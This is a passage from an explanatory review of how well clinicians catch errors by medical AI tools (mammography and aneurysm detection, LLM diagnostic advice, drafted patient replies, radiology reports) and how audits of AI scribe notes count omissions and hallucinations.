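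Experience seems to have protected against false alarms more here than in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, where even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. But the tasks differ. A neuroradiologist can follow a vessel through the scan and see that it loops, whereas BI-RADS categories involve more judgement. With three radiologists in each group, one unusually careful person could also change the results. The reference standard was the agreement of two senior neuroradiologists, because only one patient had had catheter angiography, the most reliable test.

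In their comments, two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. A clinician can thus notice a false positive and still act on it. Many of the radiologists also worried little about missed aneurysms because they trusted that the manufacturer had tuned the program to miss very little. The experiment did not test this trust because it included only false alarms and correct marks.

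Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026), in *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, report both kinds of error. Thirteen US physicians read 750 still images, with and without a program that looks for eight abnormal findings, such as a misplaced stomach or a missing structure in the brain. A third of the images showed one of these findings. The program was wrong in 12% of cases. The physicians went along with 70% of its false negatives and about three-quarters of its false positives. (The paper's percentages for the false positives don't quite agree with each other.)

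Unlike the mammography readers, these physicians caught the program's misses about as often as its false alarms. The display may be the reason, though no one has tested this. For each image, the program lists the relevant findings and labels each one "suspected" or "not suspected", so a physician who sees "not suspected" next to the stomach knows what to check. A program that only places marks on a mammogram gives no such list.

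Automation bias also doesn't explain all of the uncaught errors. Without the program, the physicians found only 54% of the abnormalities, so they would have missed many of these anyway. The paper doesn't report how they did alone on the images that the program got wrong.

With the program, the physicians' sensitivity rose to 88.5% and their specificity rose from 80.7% to 87.9%. That is a large improvement, but the program itself was right in 88% of cases, so the physicians did about as well as they would have by copying all its answers. Employees of the program's manufacturer co-wrote the paper. The physicians saw isolated still images, which made the task harder than a normal examination and probably exaggerated how much they needed help.

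### Readers who distrust the software

In one experiment, radiologists were more critical of the AI than of their colleagues. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*) imitated a screening service in which a second radiologist reviews the first reader's marks and makes the final decision. The first reader was either one of five radiologists or a commercial AI program, chosen at random for each case. Four other radiologists were the second readers, and each reviewed all 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. All marks appeared as identical boxes, and in a random half of the cases the researchers revealed who or what had made them.

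The odds that the second reader corrected the first reader's error were about twice as high when the first reader was the AI. This appears to be the opposite of automation bias. Second readers also corrected more errors when they knew whether a human or the AI had read first.

However, the second readers dismissed 13 correct marks on cancers, all made by the AI. The AI and the human first readers had each found about 84% of the cancers. After the second reading, sensitivity was 90.7% when a human had read first, but only 85.2% when the AI had. The second readers seem to have discounted the AI's marks in general, which helped them reject false marks, by far the more common kind, but also led them to reject correct ones.

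Their advantage in correcting the AI also came mainly from its false alarms. Across all first readers, the second readers corrected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) and 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%). They removed 63% of the AI's false marks on benign coarse calcifications but only 21% of those on benign masses.

These radiologists may have been so skeptical because they had first practised on ten cases and read a one-page summary of the program's accuracy and common mistakes. To build trust, Dratsch and colleagues had started with ten correct suggestions, and Kim and colleagues with five correctly marked aneurysms. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites several experiments in which what people heard about a computer aid changed how much they relied on it.

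*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even after being warned that the system was unreliable. More skepticism did not make the double reading more accurate. Final decisions were right in 80.8% of cases when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did, mainly because the AI raised more false alarms than the second readers could remove.

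### Deciding before the AI answers

If people anchor on the first answer they see, an obvious remedy is to make clinicians commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. Pesapane lists it first among the skills radiology residents should learn, calling it "the cheapest available protection against anchoring on someone else's answer".

Pesapane's own experiment gives this advice little support. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how six breast radiologists in Milan each read 200 mammograms. In 30% of them, the researchers had secretly moved the AI's rating by one category, making it wrong but plausible. They showed half of these wrong ratings before the radiologist decided and half afterwards. The radiologists followed the wrong rating in 65 of 180 cases (36%) when they saw it before deciding. When they saw it afterwards,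 they changed their own correct rating to the wrong one in 61 of 180 cases (34%).

The second figure is arguably more worrying, because the radiologist had already got those 61 cases right. When the AI comes first, some of the radiologists who agree with it would have made the same mistake alone. The least experienced readers changed correct ratings somewhat more often than the most experienced (38% and 28%), but there were only two radiologists in each group. Half of the mammograms showed cancer, and the AI was wrong far more often than a program in clinical use should be, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary screening. In a later round, heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI roughly halved both rates.

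Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested cognitive forcing with an AI that got steadily worse. The 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal with the AI's answer available. Eighteen participants were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and 11 were experienced doctors, though the paper calls them all physicians.

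Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half listened first, gave an answer and a confidence rating, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Everyone learned at the start that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. The researchers then set its answers by hand, in four blocks of ten sounds:

| Block | AI's accuracy | False positives | False negatives |
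|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 50% | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0% | 5 | 5 |

The screen showed a picture of each heart sound as it played. In the last block, the picture came from a different recording and didn't match the sound, which provided an extra clue.

Participants classified 81% of the sounds correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. In the group that answered before seeing the AI, accuracy on the first answers stayed about the same across all four blocks, so the sounds had not become harder.

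Cognitive forcing did not help. In the last block, the group that committed to an answer before seeing the AI's was less accurate (52%) than the group that saw the AI's answer first (65%), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The lower score was barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Because there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in this block, every participant who switched to its answer gave up a correct one. A participant who noticed the pattern could have scored 100% by always choosing the answer the AI did not give.

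Only 6 of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned afterwards, without being asked, that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, the number rose to 18 (37.5%).

This is surprising because the participants must have disagreed with the AI more and more often, which gave them growing evidence that something was wrong. A hypothetical participant who classifies 80% of heart sounds correctly without help would initially disagree with the AI about two or three sounds in the first block, four or five in the second, five in the third and eight in the fourth.

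The ratings suggest that many participants blamed themselves for the disagreements with the AI. Their confidence in their own answers had dropped measurably by the third block, but their trust in the AI did not drop measurably until the fourth. In the group that answered first, confidence fell even in the answers they gave before seeing the AI's, although these were as accurate as before. The researchers suspect that the advertised accuracy of 96% contributed. Self-doubt was reasonable at first, because a tool that accurate is usually right when a clinician disagrees with it. It stopped being reasonable during the second block, but participants were never given the correct answers, so the disagreements were their only evidence.

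Inexperience doesn't seem to explain this. Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, but the results were much the same after the researchers adjusted for experience and for how well people thought they could interpret heart sounds. The last block is harder to interpret because the AI's accuracy collapsed in the same block that introduced the mismatched pictures, and either could have confused people. Everybody also went through the blocks in the same order, so tiredness may have played a part, though it should have lowered the accuracy of the unaided answers too.

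### Two tests of successful oversight

Whether these participants oversaw the AI well depends on the comparison. Schlicker and colleagues propose two tests. Oversight might count as successful if the clinician and the AI together do better than the AI alone. Or it might count as successful if they do no worse than the clinician alone. In the experiment, no block passed both:

| AI's accuracy | Better than the AI alone? | At least as good as the participants alone? |
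|---|---|---|
| 90% | No (81%) | Yes |
| 60% | Yes | No |
| 50% | Yes | No |
| 0% | Yes (58%) | No |

When the AI was good, participants overruled it too often and did worse than the AI alone. When it was bad, they overruled it often enough to improve on its answers, but still did worse than they would have without it.

The first test becomes easier to pass as the AI gets worse. In the last block the AI scored zero, so a single correct answer would have been enough to pass, and 58% looks impressive by comparison. This test suits a hospital that wants to know whether a human checker adds anything to a tool it already trusts, but it is a poor test of whether the checker can protect patients when the tool fails. The second test is better for that, because it measures whether patients are worse off than they would have been with no AI.

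In the fetal ultrasound experiment, by contrast, physicians did far better with the program than alone, so they easily passed the second test, but they only about matched the program's own accuracy. If every hospital used a program that good, the second test would be easy to pass, and passing it would be little evidence that anybody was checking. A hospital also doesn't usually know which row of the table applies to it. To find out, it would have to measure the tool's current accuracy on its own patients, and that accuracy can drift after installation.

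### From the test set to the clinic

All of these experiments included far more cases of disease, or far more AI errors, than clinicians normally see. Researchers have little choice, because AI misses are rare in ordinary practice. If 4 women in 1,000 have cancer and a program misses a quarter of the cancers, a radiologist will see, on average, one such miss in every 1,000 mammograms. Taib and colleagues' readers saw 14 in a set of 60. To see that many in ordinary screening, each reader would have had to read about 14,000 mammograms.

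The choice of cases in an experiment changes how people read them. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues could measure this because they had the original decisions on their mammograms, which came from a real screening programme. In that programme, radiologists had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and 2% of the healthy women. When the study radiologists read the same mammograms without AI, in a set where half of the women had cancer, they recalled 81% of the women with cancer but also 33% of the healthy women. The researchers think the radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was in the set and became more willing to recall women. The study radiologists also lacked earlier mammograms for comparison, which may account for some of the false alarms.

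Sensitivity differed by 20 percentage points before any AI was involved, so nobody should read a catch rate from an experiment as the catch rate in a clinic. It isn't clear whether experiments overstate or understate the clinical rate. Radiologists who expect a lot of cancer search harder, so they probably catch more of an AI's misses than they would in routine work. On the other hand, users should lose trust faster in an AI that is wrong in one case in three than in one that is wrong in one case in fifty, although Schlicker and colleagues' participants were remarkably slow to lose theirs.

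Comparisons within an experiment are safer. The second readers in Sossavi and colleagues' study reviewed AI and human marks under the same conditions, so the unusual number of cancers affected both. But even a sound comparison on the AI's errors doesn't show whether the AI does more good than harm. Suppose 100 women have cancer and a program misses 25 of them. If radiologists find 71% of those 25 without the program and 39% with it, as in Taib and colleagues' experiment, they find about 8 fewer cancers with the program. The program makes up for this if it helps them find more than 8 additional cancers among the other 75 women. An experiment that reports only what happens when the AI is wrong doesn't measure that benefit. Pesapane notes that a week after Taib and colleagues' full paper appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026, the journal published a study in which AI brought the cancer detection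 rate of general radiologists closer to that of breast specialists.

Laboratory experiments also leave out much of what clinicians use to catch errors. Schlicker and colleagues' participants could not talk to the patient, take a blood pressure or order an echocardiogram. In practice, a doctor who hears a murmur that the AI has missed can do all three, and might catch more errors. But the same doctor may be tired, in a hurry and used to an AI that has been right for months, and an afternoon's experiment cannot reproduce that. Still images and recordings also don't cover every task. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* points out that nobody has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong AI suggestions during a scan, when a wrong suggestion could affect which images they take.

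Trials in real screening can show the net effect of AI support. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to standard double reading. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were about as common with AI as without it (1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women). Radiologists can therefore miss many of an AI's errors and still find more cancers with it than without it. The published rates don't show how many of the AI's misses the radiologists caught, or how many cancers they missed because its results reassured them.

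## Experiments with wrong diagnostic advice and drafts in written form

Checking a written diagnosis or a drafted letter takes more work than looking again at a mark on a mammogram. Researchers have tested how well doctors catch errors by planting them in diagnostic advice, replies to patients and radiology reports.

### Wrong diagnoses from ChatGPT

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written case descriptions to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to question a language model and judge its answers critically. For each case, they could choose to consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, along with their usual reference sources. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into three of the six. The trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's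 *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. The table shows the results from the trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, with the raw differences calculated from the averages.

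| | All advice sound (22 doctors) | Errors in 3 of 6 cases (22 doctors) | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The second row is easier to interpret, because the reasoning score depends heavily on how the researchers weighted its parts. According to Syfrah (2025), a website that reproduces trial registrations, plausible alternatives, findings that supported or opposed each one, and sensible next steps earned doctors at most one point each, while the best leading diagnosis earned 18. An earlier registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave the leading diagnosis 2 points. With those weights, the gap in the overall score would probably have been smaller.

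Both adjusted differences come from a statistical model that accounts for other differences between the groups, and both are larger than the raw ones. A likely explanation is that the doctors who got the planted errors were slightly better diagnosticians, which can easily happen despite random assignment when each group has only 22 doctors. If they would have scored 2.4 points higher than the others with the same advice, the raw gap of 11.6 points would understate the harm, and accounting for their skill would raise the gap to 14.0. The adjustment doesn't change the conclusion much, since both raw differences fall within the intervals around the adjusted ones.

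These averages also understate how much accuracy fell when the advice was wrong, if they cover all six cases, as the registered plan implies. The second group got flawed advice on only three cases and sound advice on the other three. If they did as well as the first group on the cases with sound advice, and the flawed cases were no harder than the rest, they would have named the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the flawed cases.

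Scores also varied more among the doctors who got the planted errors (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, compared with 19.7). Given the weight on the leading diagnosis, a doctor probably either recognized a wrong recommendation and scored well, or accepted it and lost most of the points.

In most of the imaging experiments, the AI's answer appeared on the screen automatically. Here the doctors chose whether to look, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician, so wrong advice can do harm even when doctors are free to ignore it. The AI can't have misled the doctors who never looked, so the average understates the effect on those who did. If the errors harmed only the 70% who looked, the drop of 18.3 points in correct leading diagnoses becomes about 26 points among them. Doctors who noticed several errors might have stopped consulting the AI, but the similar rates of use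 in the two groups give little sign that they did.

The trial can't show whether training protects doctors, because it had no untrained group, and untrained doctors might have done worse. It also had no group without ChatGPT. It compared partly wrong advice with sound advice, so it can't show whether the doctors would have been better off with no advice, which was the second of Schlicker and colleagues' tests of oversight. Sánchez counts the trial among the single or design-limited studies that can't establish how large such effects are. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether a prompt to the doctor reduces this bias.

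### Wrong suggestions during a consultation

Doctors sometimes reach the same wrong diagnosis as the AI without any help from it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens by running a diagnostic assistant in every consultation but hiding its suggestions in some of them. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient, a language model playing one of 40 deliberately difficult cases. The assistant listened and updated a list of likely diagnoses as the conversation went on. Its wrong suggestions were its own mistakes, not errors planted by the researchers.

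When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of cases if the doctor could see the suggestion and in 38.8% if it was hidden. More than two thirds of the matches that looked like deference would therefore have happened anyway, because the assistant and the doctor tend to be misled by the same cases. These are the shared blind spots from the invented example of 1,000 patients.

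The remaining 17 points may be automation bias or chance. The statistical model gave each doctor and case its own baseline, because doctors differ in skill and cases in difficulty. It estimated that the odds of matching a wrong suggestion were about twice as high when the doctor could see it, but the interval ran from slightly lower odds to five times higher.

Overall, the assistant helped doctors, whose top three diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because the doctors weren't allowed to look anything up in either condition. Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, is among the authors' affiliations.

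Unlike the doctors reading Qazi's written cases, these doctors could test a suggestion by asking the patient about another symptom or requesting a simulated physical examination. They could not order scans or laboratory tests, which family doctors in real practice often use to settle a diagnosis, though usually after the patient has gone home.

### Replies to patients

The doctors in Qazi's experiment had to make their own diagnosis, so even those who read ChatGPT's answer had to do some work on the case. When the AI drafts a reply to a patient, the doctor can send it without doing any.

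In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington to handle 18 invented patient messages. Each message came with an AI draft, which the physician could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics lists in *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The second column of the table gives the knowledge or source a physician would need to notice each error.

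| Error in the draft | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| A typo in the name of a medicine | Knowing the name, or checking the patient's medication list |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Knowing or looking up the current guidance |
| No response to urgent signs of a possible blood clot | Reading the patient's message and recognising the signs |
| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis treated as a stomach bug | Reading the message and thinking of diabetes |

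In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors. The average physician missed two thirds of them, and only one physician corrected all four. Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent the faulty text unchanged.

At least 13 physicians missed each error, but at most nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four must have edited each faulty draft and left the error in. They may have added a greeting or softened a sentence. A clinic that assumed edited drafts had been checked would have counted these as successes.

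Afterwards, 95% of the 20 physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them and 75% judged them safe to use. Nineteen had sent at least one error, so at least 14 had both let an error through and considered the drafts safe. Their judgment is understandable, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error, and a physician who missed the errors in the other four would have thought all 18 were good. User surveys therefore can't show that a drafting tool is safe, because users' opinions depend on which errors they caught.

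A reader of the ketoacidosis draft may have to supply much that the draft leaves out. In diabetic ketoacidosis, the body has too little insulin to use sugar, so it burns fat instead, and acids build up in the blood. Without treatment, it can kill a child within days or even hours. Like a stomach virus, it often causes vomiting and stomach pain. The signs that point to diabetes include great thirst, frequent urination, weight loss, deep and fast breathing, and fruity-smelling breath.

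The message described a child with textbook signs, and the AI drafted a generic answer about stomach viruses. Such an answer may contain no false sentence. Rest and small sips of fluid are sensible advice for a child with a virus. To notice the problem, the physician has to read the original message closely and ask what else could cause these symptoms before the draft settles the question. Checking the chart for diabetes isn't enough, since ketoacidosis is often the first sign that a child has the disease. The physician must then replace the reply altogether and tell the family to get the child to emergency care. Five of the 20 caught it. (The published figures don't quite fit together: if 15 physicians missed this error and at least 13 missed each of the others, the average share missed should be at least 67.5%, slightly above the reported 66.6%.)

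A physician who worked through every message like this would be writing the replies, and the draft would save only some typing. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI drafts for patient portal replies* describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 real message conversations. The analysis found that drafts didn't consistently save clinicians work and sometimes added editing.

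Biro and colleagues tested each kind of error with a single message, so a low catch rate may reflect that message as much as the kind of error. The simulation also removed some things that protect real patients, such as a family doctor who knows the child or who phones because something in the message sounds wrong. On the other hand, the physicians knew they were in a study, and in a real clinic they would have been answering messages between appointments.

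### Planted errors in radiology reports

Biro's physicians had to understand the patient's problem, judge the draft and answer. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), participants only had to find errors. Twelve radiologists at different stages of their careers proofread 100 Chinese emergency reports, half of which contained one or two planted errors, 64 in all. Humans had written the original reports, so the study doesn't directly measure trust in AI. It shows how well specialists find wrong words in medical text when they are looking for them.

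They caught between 36% and 94% of the errors. The table pools the paper's counts for the four radiologists at each level.

| Planted error | Residents | Attending radiologists | Senior radiologists | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission (12) | 44% | 67% | 75% | 62% |
| Wrong word inserted or substituted (8) | 41% | 59% | 88% | 63% |
| Spelling (14) | 54% | 64% | 77% | 65% |
| Wrong side of the body (18) | 57% | 75% | 88% | 73% |
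| Other, such as a wrong date or unit (12) | 23% | 65% | 77% | 55% |

Individual radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of omissions. The abstract gives a figure of 25% for one resident, but the paper's table shows that this resident caught 5 out of 12, or 42%. One radiologist's counts by type add up to three fewer than the paper's total for that person, a gap too small to matter here.

The radiologists' main fault was overlooking errors. In total they missed about a third of them, even though they didn't rush, taking between 109 and 193 seconds per report. They wrongly flagged only 2 to 8 of the 100 reports.

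Knowing what to look for may help radiologists catch errors. They worked in two groups of six, and the second group's conditions imitated those of an AI model that had first seen six example reports, one with a left-right mix-up. The two residents in the first group caught 12 of 36 errors about the side of the body (each read the same 18), and the two in the second group caught 29 of 36. If the second group did see the examples, the one mix-up may have taught them to compare "left" and "right" between sections. But the groups were made up of different people, and the second pair of residents could have caught more errors just because they were more careful.

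Half of the reports in the experiment contained errors, far more than a proofreader would normally see. When the researchers ran the AI model DeepSeek-R1 on 800 real reports that no senior physician had yet reviewed, it flagged 207, and two senior radiologists confirmed errors in 117 of those. Omissions were the most common kind, with 56. Wrong-side errors, which the radiologists in the experiment had caught most often, were the least common, with 6.

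### Wrong statements and omissions

In the two experiments with human readers, omissions were not clearly harder to catch than false sentences, though one would expect them to be. Shen's radiologists caught 62% of omissions and 63% of wrong words. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians in the patient message study caught omissions about as often as objective errors.

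AI checkers, by contrast, are much worse at catching omissions than added or altered facts. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with one sound note and one in which a single fact had been removed, added or altered. Language models read the consultation transcript and graded the notes. When a fact had been added or altered, the models gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on how the researchers set them up. When a fact was missing, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, where chance would give 50%.

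Rewording the instructions made little difference. It helped to have the model first list the facts established in the consultation and then look for each one in the note. This replaces a vague question (is anything missing?) with a series of simple ones. Even so, the better of the two methods flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions.

This suggests why the human readers did as well with omissions as with false statements, since both experiments gave them something like a list. A radiology report has a findings section, which describes what the images show, and an impression, which sums up what the findings mean. In one of Shen's examples, the findings mention fluid in the sinuses and the impression reads "normal study". A proofreader can find this omission by comparing the two sections. Some omissions were even easier to spot because they created false statements. Dropping "no" from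 "no fracture", for example, leaves a report of a fracture. In the message study, physicians could compare the reply with the patient's own words and rely on their training for anything those words didn't cover.

If the findings had never mentioned the fluid, a proofreader would have had nothing to compare the impression with. A clinician checking an ambient scribe's note is often closer to that situation, because their memory may be the only other record of the conversation. The equal catch rates therefore probably don't apply to scribes, whose omissions make up a large share of the errors that audits report. The rates are also uncertain because Shen's radiologists all read the same 12 omissions and 8 wrong words, so a few unusually easy or difficult items could hide a real difference of 10 percentage points or more.

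A fact missing from its proper place in a note may still leave a trace elsewhere. Fox and colleagues found that about a third of the facts in their notes appeared more than once, and many of their attempts to remove every mention of a fact failed for this reason. A trace could alert a reader, for example when the conclusion cites an examination finding that the examination section doesn't contain, but it could also make the note seem complete. Both of the methods that had improved the AI checkers failed when a full restatement of the missing fact remained elsewhere in the note.

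### Why fluent text is hard to doubt

Many of the errors Shen's team planted are the kind people make when they type fast or reuse an old template. Examples include choosing the wrong Chinese character for the right sound, writing "left" in the findings and "right" in the impression, and giving a lesion's size as 1.2 centimetres in one place and 1.2 millimetres in another. Such errors are dangerous, but they also serve as a warning. A senior radiologist who finds two spelling mistakes in a resident's report has reason to suspect the resident was in a hurry, and will read the rest more carefully.

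Text from a language model contains few warnings of this kind. The model produces each word to fit the text so far, so its spelling, grammar and medical vocabulary stay correct whether or not the content is true. The same process tends to make errors consistent. If the model puts a fracture in the wrong hand in the findings, it will probably do the same in the impression. When the two sections agree, a reader can find the mistake only by checking the image or the patient.

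Fluent prose can also look like evidence of competence. When a colleague writes a well-organised paragraph that weighs three diagnoses in the proper terms, that is some evidence that they understand the case, because few people could write it otherwise. But a language model can write such a paragraph about a case it has got wrong. Sarah Preum, one of the Dartmouth researchers, said that AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one", and NEJM Clinician calls this danger a "fluency trap".

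None of these experiments tested this explanation directly. A direct test would give doctors the same wrong diagnosis in polished and in clumsy prose and compare how often they accept it. One result from the message study suggests that polish is only part of the problem. The misspelt medicine name was a visible slip that should have made readers suspicious, but at least 13 of the 20 physicians sent it anyway.

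## Audits of AI-written notes in everyday use

Experiments with planted errors measure how many mistakes clinicians miss, but they can't show how many an ambient scribe makes. For that, an auditor has to compare a sample of its notes with another account of each consultation and count the differences that matter. The count depends heavily on which account the auditor uses.

Suppose a doctor silently examines a patient's ear, and the patient mentions a herbal supplement that the doctor has forgotten by the evening. The AI scribe's draft omits both. If the doctor audits the draft from memory, they will count the missing ear examination as an error, but not the missing supplement. An auditor with a recording will count the supplement but not the examination, because nobody mentioned it aloud. A colleague who has only the draft and the older chart will probably count neither.

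### Physicians rating their own drafts

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 clinic notes. The health system asked each physician to rate 20 drafts from their own consultations. Most rated fewer, so the results cover 356 notes. The physicians also scored each problem from 0 to 5 for how much harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

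| Problem in the draft | Notes affected (of 356) | Rated 4 or 5 for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Something said in the visit that didn't belong in the note, or that the scribe attributed to the wrong person | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

The 23 problems in the last column came from 19 notes (5.3%). One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which the physician had not proposed, and another wrongly listed the patient as having diabetes. If the rated notes were typical, the scribe produced about 400 drafts with errors this serious in two months.

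Physicians who judge their own notes can count only the errors they notice. In the survey, they reported whether the draft left out anything they would have included in a note written without AI, and a physician who has forgotten a detail will answer no. Physicians made half of the ratings more than 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter more than 21 hours after. The radiologists in Shen and colleagues' experiment, who were also looking for errors, caught about two thirds of them. If the Davis physicians caught the same share of omissions, roughly 27% of the drafts had them.

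The same question can also inflate the count, because a physician may report something as missing from the draft when nobody said it aloud, as with the silent ear examination. The physicians had volunteered to try the scribe early, which may have made them more forgiving than their colleagues.

### Scripts and test recordings

*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) describes a test at MedStar Health that depended less on memory. The researchers turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A researcher read the patient's lines and a resident read the physician's, while one of two commercial scribes recorded them. The residents then checked the draft notes for errors right after reading the conversations aloud. They found 127 errors in 31 of 44 drafts (70%), including 88 omissions, an average of two per draft across all 44.

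At Davis, physicians reported a problem in only 32% of drafts. Memory probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the visits differed, the scribes may have differed too, and 11 scripts is a small sample. But as Biro points out, finding omissions depends most on memory.

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examines how the province chose the scribes that it recommends to doctors. The purchasing agency sent the same two simulated recordings to every bidder, and medical professionals compared the resulting notes with the recordings. All 20 of the vendors that won approval had submitted notes with errors:

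| Error | Approved vendors (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Invented content, such as a referral for therapy or "no masses found" | 9 |
| Missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one recording | 17 |
| Missed such details in both recordings | 6 |

These are shares of vendors, so they are weak evidence of how often any one scribe makes errors. Because every vendor received the same recordings, one unclear drug name could account for all 12 wrong drugs. On the other hand, the vendors produced their notes offline and only signed a statement that they had not edited them. A vendor could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best note, so the notes doctors get may be worse.

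The errors had little influence on which vendors won approval. Accuracy made up 4% of a bidder's score, compared with 30% for its presence in Ontario, and a vendor could have been approved with a zero for accuracy. The responsible minister replied that medical practitioners will always review the notes before a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). The Auditor General of Ontario had found that the province did not require doctors to confirm in the software that they had reviewed the notes.

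### One set of notes under four standards

An auditor with a full transcript still has to decide which differences between the transcript and the note matter. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, measured how much that decision changes the audit's result. They ran 142 consultations, none from a working clinic, through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. Some consultations were recordings of British family doctors with actors as patients, some were simulated American visits, and the researchers wrote the rest.

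An AI model searched the notes and flagged 5,898 possible errors as important enough to review. Two AI models from different companies then compared each note with the transcript, under instructions to reject a proposed error if the note was at all defensible. A third model settled disagreements. The panel upheld 618 findings, which represent roughly 265 distinct errors because several searches often found the same one. At least one finding was upheld in 177 notes (31.3%). The scribes had no access to patient records. Excluding invented names, sexes and dates, which a record might have prevented, the figure is 24.8%.

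The researchers then took 115 of the notes and compared four ways of reviewing the same proposed errors:

| Reviewer | Instruction | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Harsher AI model alone | Reject if the note is defensible | 27.8% |
| Full panel | Reject if the note is defensible | 27.8% |
| Gentler AI model alone | Reject if the note is defensible | 54.8% |
| Harsher AI model alone | Keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected | 96.5% |

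Two AI scribes could be equally good even if one vendor tells a hospital that 28% of notes contain an error and another says 97%.

The panel's figure is near the strict end of this range. Two clinicians, one of them an author, reviewed 13 important errors that the panel had rejected and judged all 13 to be real. They also upheld 32 of the 33 findings that the panel had accepted. But they approved 45 of the 46 items they saw, so they may simply tend to agree with whatever somebody flags. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians often disagreed about whether flagged errors were genuine. In a preprint from a scribe vendor, clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes.

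The strict instruction also changes which errors get counted. Omissions made up 23% of the panel's findings, compared with 69% in the MedStar test. The panel could confirm a wrong dose by checking the transcript, but it had to judge whether a missing detail belonged in the note, and it rejected most of the suspected omissions. In a quarter of the rejected omissions that the researchers sampled, the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. The census found an omission in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% at Davis, but the methods differ so much that the agreement may be a coincidence.

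Employees of Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, wrote the study, so they have a commercial interest in showing that scribes need evaluation. They used none of the company's commercial products and published their findings and instructions. But they did not name the scribes or release the notes, so nobody else can check the figures for each product.

### Notes that clinicians write

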